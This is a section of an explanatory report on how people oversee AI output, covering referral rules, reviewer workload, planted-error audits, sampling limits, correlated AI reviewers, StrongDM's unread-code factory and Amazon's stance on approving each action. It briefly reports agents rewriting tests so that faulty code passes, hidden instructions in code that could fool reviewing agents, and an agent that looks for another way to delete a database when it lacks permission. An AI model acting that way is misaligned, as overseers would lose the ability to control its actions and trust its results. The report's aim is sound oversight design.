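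Having people review larger decisions seems to suit software best, because a programmer can often tell from a plan that an agent has misunderstood the program. It could also work in advertising, where a client who can't read 4,000 versions of an ad could still approve the permitted claims, the discounts and the budget. The client would still need a way to find out if the AI drew a product that doesn't exist.

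### Selective referral

Under selective referral, the AI handles some cases alone and sends the others to a person. *CURA* (2026), which applies the idea to computer-use agents, traces it to Chow's work in 1970 on when a system should decline to answer. The expected loss from a decision is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is. A case should go to a person if:

AI's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the review

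Suppose that a wrong decision on a prescription renewal does $2,000 of harm on average, that a doctor's review costs $10, and that 1% of the doctor's decisions are wrong. A reviewed renewal then costs $30, made up of $20 in expected harm and $10 for the doctor's time. The AI should therefore refer any case in which its chance of being wrong is above 1.5%.

Suppose there are 1,000 requests, and the AI estimates its chance of error at 0.5% for 900 of them and 10% for the other 100. The last row of the table shows the result if the AI is actually wrong in 4% of the 900.

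| Arrangement | 900 confident cases | 100 doubtful cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | $9,000 | $20,000 | $29,000 |
| Doctor reviews every case | $27,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Doctor reviews only the doubtful cases | $9,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| The same, but the AI is overconfident | $72,000 | $3,000 | $75,000 |

Referral costs less than half as much as either alternative if the AI's confidence is accurate. But if the AI is overconfident, referral costs two and a half times as much as having the doctor review everything. The doctor could not tell, because the referred cases would look the same either way. Someone has to check some of the cases the AI was confident about to find out whether it was right to be.

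The rule can also fail because the doctor gets only the difficult cases. A doctor who is wrong 1% of the time on ordinary renewals may be wrong far more often on these. If the doctor and the AI were each wrong in 10% of the doubtful cases, each review would cost $10 without reducing the error rate. An employer should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on the referred cases, not on the whole caseload.

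Referral may also help the doctor catch a larger share of the errors in the shorter queue, which the formula leaves out. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and in this example 10% of the decisions in the doctor's queue are wrong, compared with 1.45% of all the AI's decisions.

*CURA* adds an alarm from outside the agent. It compares the agent's activity record and screenshots with those of successful runs, and escalates runs that look risky. This could catch some cases in which an agent is wrongly confident, but it would presumably work less well when an agent does the wrong thing without visible difficulty.

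Medicine suits selective referral well because later tests can show whether the AI's confidence was justified. Utah's chatbot already passes complex requests to a doctor, and the Danish study of chest X-rays tested a similar arrangement. A law firm would do better to refer work by type than by the AI's confidence, since the AI can present an invented case as confidently as a real one. The firm could use software to confirm that each case exists and have a lawyer read every passage that describes what a court decided.

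### Workload and screens

#### Limits, breaks and rotation

An employer can limit each reviewer to the number of outputs they have time to review properly. The employer can hold any output above the limit, give it to somebody else, or release it without review, as long as nobody describes it as reviewed.

Gaube and colleagues list available time and resources among the organizational conditions for effective oversight. Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks. They would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They did not test these measures. The best support for breaks comes from the older vigilance experiments.

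Rotation can also preserve skill if people spend part of their time working without AI. Suppose that AI halves the time a junior lawyer needs for a memo. If the lawyer writes every fifth memo unaided, the five take 20% longer than with AI throughout, but 40% less time than with no AI. The extra time may be worthwhile if the lawyer will one day supervise others, although nobody has shown how much unaided practice it takes to remain a good reviewer.

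Protected time, which an employer sets aside only for review, matters most when reviewers also have another job. The local counsel in Delaware who received a brief at the last minute needed time more than a better screen. But the heart-sound trial suggests that extra time alone may not be enough.

#### Evidence beside each claim

A screen can save a reviewer time by showing the evidence next to the claim it supports. For example, a lawyer might see the relevant paragraph of a decision beside the sentence that cites it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of design in three studies of 12 people each.

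The first study used an existing screen that listed everything the agent had done. People found it long and repetitive, and they missed small but important errors. When they worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, they got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

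The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The flowchart may have made this mistake more likely because it shows the process well.

The final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants and may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have considered the design a success.

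Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people were more likely to follow wrong AI suggestions when the AI also gave its reasoning in writing. Highlighting parts of the text made no notable difference. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A paragraph from a court decision meets that condition because a lawyer can read it in a minute, whereas checking an AI's account of why its legal strategy is sound would require the lawyer to work out the strategy again.

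#### Three months of real oversight work

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. *Action research*, in which researchers change a real workplace and study the effects with the people who work there, can show what happens after the novelty wears off. An October 2026 study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The students had already received the AI's answers, so the comments could only improve later ones.

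The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and felt free to do the job in their own way. They mainly complained that the work was repetitive, that they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect, and that the job gave them no contact with the students. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons."

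In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes:

- A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review.
- Tutors could save a conversation for later.
- They could share interesting conversations with one another.
- They could send messages to students.
- An inbox gave them feedback on their comments.
- The researchers revised the AI's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments.

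Tutors most valued the sharing feature and the filter, which let them pick more stimulating conversations. Their sense of mastering the task rose in all but one case. But they remained unsure whether their comments mattered, since the AI had changed only once. The researchers conclude that a better interface can't make up for a system that doesn't respond to what reviewers report.

The tutors also disagreed about what the AI should do. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. Someone in charge has to choose the standard, because otherwise no one can say which outputs are faulty or calculate a catch rate.

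The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they found, and eight people used the new screen for only about three weeks. It also didn't examine whether reviewers who can filter cases choose the most interesting ones and leave the dull ones unread. If they do, the cases they read will not show how often the AI goes wrong. An employer could let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

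The findings probably apply best to other jobs where people read large numbers of AI conversations afterwards, such as customer service or patient messaging. They also suggest that telling reviewers what happened to the errors they reported would be an easy improvement in any profession.

### Measuring the reviewer

Whichever of these designs an employer uses, it still needs to know how many errors its own reviewers catch. It can measure this by planting known errors in ordinary work, as researchers do in experiments. A reviewer who catches 22 of 40 planted errors has a catch rate of 55%, but with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 70%.

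Narrowing that range to five points on either side would take about 380 planted errors. That is a lot for one reviewer, but each member of a team of ten would need to review only 38 to measure the team's overall rate. Planted errors are therefore better for judging how a team arranges its work than for ranking the people in it. The employer should also count how many correct outputs the team rejects.

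The number of planted errors affects the result. Suppose that 0.5% of an AI's outputs are faulty and a reviewer handles 20 outputs a day. If the employer plants errors in another 4%, or 40 over 50 working days, the reviewer sees nine times as many errors as before. The reviewer will probably object more readily, so the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate before the test. The employer can avoid this problem by planting errors at the same rate permanently. The reviewer may then catch more of the real errors too, but will probably also reject more sound work.

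Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. The people who checked emissions figures were much better at spotting garbled numbers than subtler errors, so an employer who planted only garbled numbers would overestimate how well checkers catch real errors.

Most importantly, a planted error that the reviewer misses must not be released. This is fairly easy in software, where a team can block the faulty change automatically, and in advertising, where the employer can plant an unauthorized discount in an ad and hold the ad back. Planting errors is riskier in a brief due in an hour or a message to a sick patient. Employers in law and medicine could instead mix realistic cases about invented clients or patients into the reviewer's work.

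Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest watching for falling review times, fewer disagreements with the AI, and fewer requests for more information. These signs are easier to collect but ambiguous, because a reviewer may also speed up as they learn the job or disagree less because the AI has improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may learn to recognize planted errors instead of looking for real ones.

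#### Review as a control that needs evidence

The pharmaceutical industry is used to proving that its safeguards work, and some of its researchers want the same proof for human review. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for AI agents that help develop drugs and run clinical trials. They based it on 113 sources, a comparison of existing rules and interviews with 18 experts.

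The framework has companies rate the risk of a use before counting any safeguards. The rating depends on how much the agent can do by itself, whether its actions can be undone, how well people can trace them, and what could happen to patients. It should also reflect what the agent could do if a safeguard failed, not only what it is supposed to do. A company therefore can't call a dangerous system low-risk just because an employee approves its output. It has to specify that review as a control and validate it as part of the whole workflow.

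Burugupalli and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses hospitals for a clinical trial. One part of the system may read the trial's requirements correctly and another may find the right enrollment records, but the final ranking will be misleading if the system fails to pass on each hospital's current capacity. A reviewer who sees only the ranking has little chance of noticing. The employer could expose this weakness with a planted-error test that removes the capacity figures and records whether the reviewer asks for them.

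The researchers applied the framework to four kinds of work, including choosing hospitals and rescuing trials that recruit too few patients. They haven't shown that it reduces errors, and they acknowledge that others need to test whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions. Most of them work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA, which would benefit from a workable way to use agents. The framework is still stricter than the laws on human review, because it requires evidence that the review works.

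| Design | Strength of evidence | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed, with a clear gain in 2021 and several later failures | Time for a first answer in every case | People still give up right answers when they doubt themselves |
| Questioning a plan's assumptions | Promising, from one experiment with 214 people | A short delay before each review | Adding a second kind of question may cancel the gain |
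| Approving a plan | Modest, from a comparison with 48 people | Time before the work starts | People are not much better at stopping a bad action later |
| Selective referral | Strong in theory, but dependent on accurate confidence | Continued checks on the AI's confidence | Nobody sees the errors the AI is confident about |
| Volume limits, breaks and rotation | Indirect, mostly from older research on attention | More staff or slower work | Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks information |
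| Evidence beside each claim | Weak, from three studies of 12 people | Redesigning the screen | People become more confident in the errors they miss |
| Planted errors in ordinary work | Strong for measuring reviewers, limited for improving them | Making realistic faults and keeping them from getting out | Reviewers may learn to spot only the planted faults |

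## Oversight without reading every output: sampling, automated checks and reversible release

All the designs tested so far need someone to look at the work, or at least at the plan for it. When an AI system produces far more than anyone can read, people can still write the specification, choose the tests, limit what the system may do, audit some of the outputs, and keep the power to stop the system or undo its work. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, argues that an agent should get only as much autonomy as people can verify reliably and with little effort. That amount varies widely with the kind of error.

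### What a sample can show

Suppose an advertiser checks 300 ads drawn at random from the 100,000 that its AI made last month and finds no errors. If 1% of all the ads had errors, the chance of drawing 300 without any would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The advertiser can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 300 error-free ads drawn from a million would give about the same limit.

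An error rate just below 1% would still mean almost 1,000 faulty ads. That may be tolerable if the faults are typing errors, but not if they are illegal health claims. If one ad in 1,000 makes such a claim, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the advertiser would have to check about 3,000 ads. At 15 minutes each, that would take one person over four months.

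Small samples are most misleading when a few errors do most of the harm. If one in 1,000 of the AI's ads makes an illegal claim that costs the company $50,000, the average loss is $50 per ad, yet about three out of four random samples of 300 ads would contain no illegal claims.

The number of outputs in the sample matters much more than the percentage. Utah's agreement with Doctronic eventually requires doctors to review 5–10% of renewals each month. If the service handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would be 50, and finding no errors in it would show only that the error rate was below about 6%. At 20,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would be 1,000, and finding no errors would lower that limit to about 0.3%. These limits assume that the auditor never misses an error. If a clean sample would otherwise put an advertiser's error rate below 1%, an auditor who catches only 60% of errors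 would raise that limit to about 1.7%.

An auditor can use the same hours better by sampling most heavily where mistakes would be worst. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 ads mention health, an auditor who checks 300 of those and finds no faults can infer that at most about 20 of the 2,000 are faulty.

Even a well-designed audit prevents very little harm directly, because nobody checks the other 99,700 ads. It helps only if someone pauses or repairs the system when the audit finds too many errors, so the company should set that limit in advance.

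### Checks that share a blind spot

Software can check every output, and a second program can check again. If each check misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If both have the same blind spots, the second check catches nothing new and 10% still get through. Between these extremes, for two checks with the same miss rate:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

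Here m is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for identical ones.

When one AI reviews another's work, the correlation between their errors (ρ) can be well above zero. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. With that correlation, two checks that each miss 10% of errors would both miss about 4.5% of them, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and by the same formula even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. The answer key may have been wrong on a few of those items, but a majority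 vote would not have corrected the rest.

Companies often try to avoid this by using models from different developers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%, so a different model adds somewhat more. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors without removing the shared blind spot. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), mixing families didn't even lower the correlation. The second model helped most when its errors differed most from the first one's, whichever company had made it. A firm would do better to measure that difference on its own work than to choose models by developer.

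A person and an AI may complement each other better than two AIs do. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to public software projects, each containing a known bug. The best AI reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. The projects' own reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging. Together, they and the AI would have caught 82.1%, close to the 86% expected if their misses were independent.

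The 50% catch rate for people comes from the test's design. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging, so the figure doesn't show how many bugs people normally catch. The test also excluded bugs that nobody ever found and did not measure false alarms. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be valid. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

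Adding more AI reviewers helped less. Using several agents raised one model's catch rate by an average of 2.8 points but cost almost four times as much, and pooling reviews from three different models worked no better than pooling three from the same model. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the author's comment and description both stated what the code was meant to do. Running the code might have exposed the fault, but the AI reviewers ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

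The AI reviewers also did considerably worse on one large company's private code, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the program. Yang and colleagues conclude that only narrow, low-consequence changes should be released without human review.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace compulsory human review for most changes, because human review of AI-written code is often in name only and can't keep pace with the agents. To catch errors that an AI reviewer misses, Monperrus mainly proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, given the evidence that agents' errors can be correlated. Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and one hidden instruction might fool several agents.

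Automated code review products are already on sale or in testing. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). If a team also used Claude to write its code, the same family of models would be writing and reviewing it.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* adds that even two different models need something outside the code to check it against. Without a specification, the second model can compare code only with other code, so it can't detect that a working program does the wrong job. A database of real court decisions provides this outside check for a legal brief, because an invented case won't be in it even if every model accepts the case as real.

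### StrongDM's unread code

StrongDM sells software that controls which people and programs can get into a company's systems. In July 2025 it formed a three-person team whose rules forbid people to write or review the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) attributes these rules to a change in what AI agents could do. Before late 2024, an agent that worked on a program for a long time accumulated errors until the program collapsed. With a newer model, long runs began to improve programs.

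Ordinary tests couldn't replace a person reading the code. A program that always answers "true" can pass a narrow test without doing anything useful, and an agent that can edit a test can rewrite it so that faulty code passes. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and kept them where the coding agents couldn't see them. Other AI models judge the results. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the share of runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

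To run the scenarios safely, the team had agents build working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who saw an early version in October 2025, compares the method to hiring an outside team to test the product aggressively.

Thousands of runs an hour would quickly meet the sample sizes calculated above, but the runs aren't a random sample of what customers will do. They put an upper limit on the likely failure rate only for situations that somebody thought to include. The score also counts all failures equally, so at 99.9% satisfaction, the 10 failures in 10,000 runs could be badly arranged pages or cases where a dismissed employee got into the payroll.

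People choose and shape the scenarios, so they can leave out an important one. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the AI judging the results may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. The copied services create a similar risk, because a program could pass every scenario and then fail with the real Slack. Jay Taylor, who built the copies, reduced that risk by requiring them to work with the public software that programmers already use to connect to each service. That gave the team a standard that its own agents had not written.

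Stanford Law School also asks whether the engineers, the AI's developer or the company that sold the product would be liable if unread code let an intruder in. StrongDM could accept liability by contract, but software contracts still carry disclaimers written when people read the code. Customers would also struggle to judge the risk beforehand, since no industry standard defines what satisfaction score is good enough.

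Another worry is that nobody will understand the program when it breaks. Osmani describes how Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, ran a fully automated process for about four months without anyone reading the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking work to trace by hand. This is one account with few details, but a team watching only its test scores could easily miss such a problem until late. Osmani would let agents work unread where checks are easy to run, frequent and hard to fake, and keep people reviewing login systems and billing. StrongDM's product is much closer to the second group.

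The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. At $100 an hour, $1,000 would pay a programmer to read code for ten hours.

Neither McCarthy nor Willison gives a defect rate, so the results so far are mostly commercial. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on March 5, 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for companies that build software this way. The product makes an agent wait at high-consequence steps, such as releasing code to live systems, until a person approves with a key.

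This suggests that the new owner expects customers to want a named person behind each release. StrongDM's team hasn't necessarily abandoned its rules, since the product is for customers and a person can approve a release without reading the code. The key proves that this person was present and approved the release, but not that they checked anything.

### Making mistakes smaller and easier to undo

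A company can also limit how far an unread error spreads through a *staged release*, in which it gives a new version to a few customers first. Suppose it starts with 1,000 of its 100,000 customers. If a fault affects one customer in 100, about ten of the first group will run into it, and the company can withdraw the version before it affects roughly 990 others. But like a small sample, a staged release can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in the first group will run into it.

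A spending limit restricts how much money an error can lose, even if nobody detects the error. An advertiser that spends at most $20 on each new ad before a further check can't lose more than $20 in fees on a bad one by that point, although the ad may still mislead the people who see it. An automatic stop, such as a rule that pauses an agent when refunds double, works only if the harm affects the number it monitors.

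In *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends gradually giving an agent more permissions as it sustains reliable performance and removing them if its performance drops. This is sensible for common errors, but a thousand correct $20 refunds are weak evidence of how an agent will handle its first $20,000 refund.

The limits also have to hold when the agent keeps trying to finish its task. AWS advises enforcing them outside the agent, in a "security box" that all its interactions with the outside world must pass through. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes similar advice, including blocking any action nobody has allowed and keeping backups that the agent's credentials can't access. If a database is deleted, a company with such a backup loses some hours of work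 instead of all its records.

In December 2026, AWS introduced a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical proof to hold AI agents to a customer's rules. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, the aim is to spare companies from having a person review critical decisions. A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test, but only for the rules somebody wrote. For example, a rule against refunds above $500 would stop a $600 refund but allow a thousand undeserved refunds of $400.

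How much anyone can undo varies greatly between the four professions:

| Output | What people can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Withdraw it within minutes | Customers have already seen it or bought the product |
| Code change | Restore the previous version | Leaked data stays leaked, and deleted data is lost without a backup |
| Filed brief | Correct or withdraw it | The judge has read it, may already have ruled, and may punish the lawyer |
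| Dispensed drug | Warn the patient to stop taking it | The patient may already have taken some |

The first two are easier to release unread, but not in every case. A code change that only alters a button's color is easy to reverse, but one that sends customers' records to the wrong address is hard to undo.

A delay before release can make some outputs easier to reverse. A law firm could finish its briefs a day before the deadline, and a renewal service could process requests several days before a patient runs out, so that a check can still stop a mistake. The extra time helps only if a person or a program uses it to look for errors, and it isn't available for an emergency motion or a patient who has already run out of tablets.

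### The dispute over approving each action

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard." The technology news site The Next Web illustrates his argument with a new hospital nurse who responds to every alarm at first but, after weeks of false ones, becomes less disciplined and fails to respond to a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to decline in the same way, from doing a good job to an okay one and soon a poor one. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports this view.

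Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Amazon also bans destructive actions, limits each agent to a maximum set of permissions, and narrows those permissions for each task.

Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof. An agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and rebuilding it, and may look for another way to do so if it lacks permission. Brandwine says telling the agent why the action would cause harm works much better than a bare refusal. That may well be true, but an explanation only influences the agent, so the company still needs a limit the agent can't get around.

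Amazon has a commercial reason to take this position. Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026) points out that Amazon sells the services companies use to run agents, and that human checkpoints slow those agents down. But after outages in its own systems, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal page. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* comments that such reviews need the people Amazon has been laying off.

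Amazon's advice to customers is less radical than Brandwine's remarks might suggest. AWS recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one person's approval for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* advises starting with human checkpoints and removing each one when measured results justify it. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* (2026) also describes Brandwine as objecting to human supervision when it is done at a high pace.

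Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many actions a person should approve. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person spends five minutes on each, approving them all would take almost 42 hours. If only five of the actions move money or delete data, approving those takes 25 minutes, and the person is less likely to be worn out.

Some people think certain decisions need a person no matter how rarely the AI is wrong. Utah's medical licensing board took this position, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment. Even Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility, and some laws require a person regardless. Measuring the AI's error rate can't settle this dispute, because it is partly about who should decide and who must answer for the result.

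Brandwine's scheme meets the demand that someone be accountable, at least inside the company. It avoids the pretense of "liability laundering", which is IBM's term, according to The Next Web, for using a human in the loop mainly to take the blame. But it doesn't give the person affected a hearing. If an agent wrongly refuses a patient's claim, a log naming the employee who deployed the agent is of little use to the patient unless that employee or someone else has the authority to listen and change the decision.
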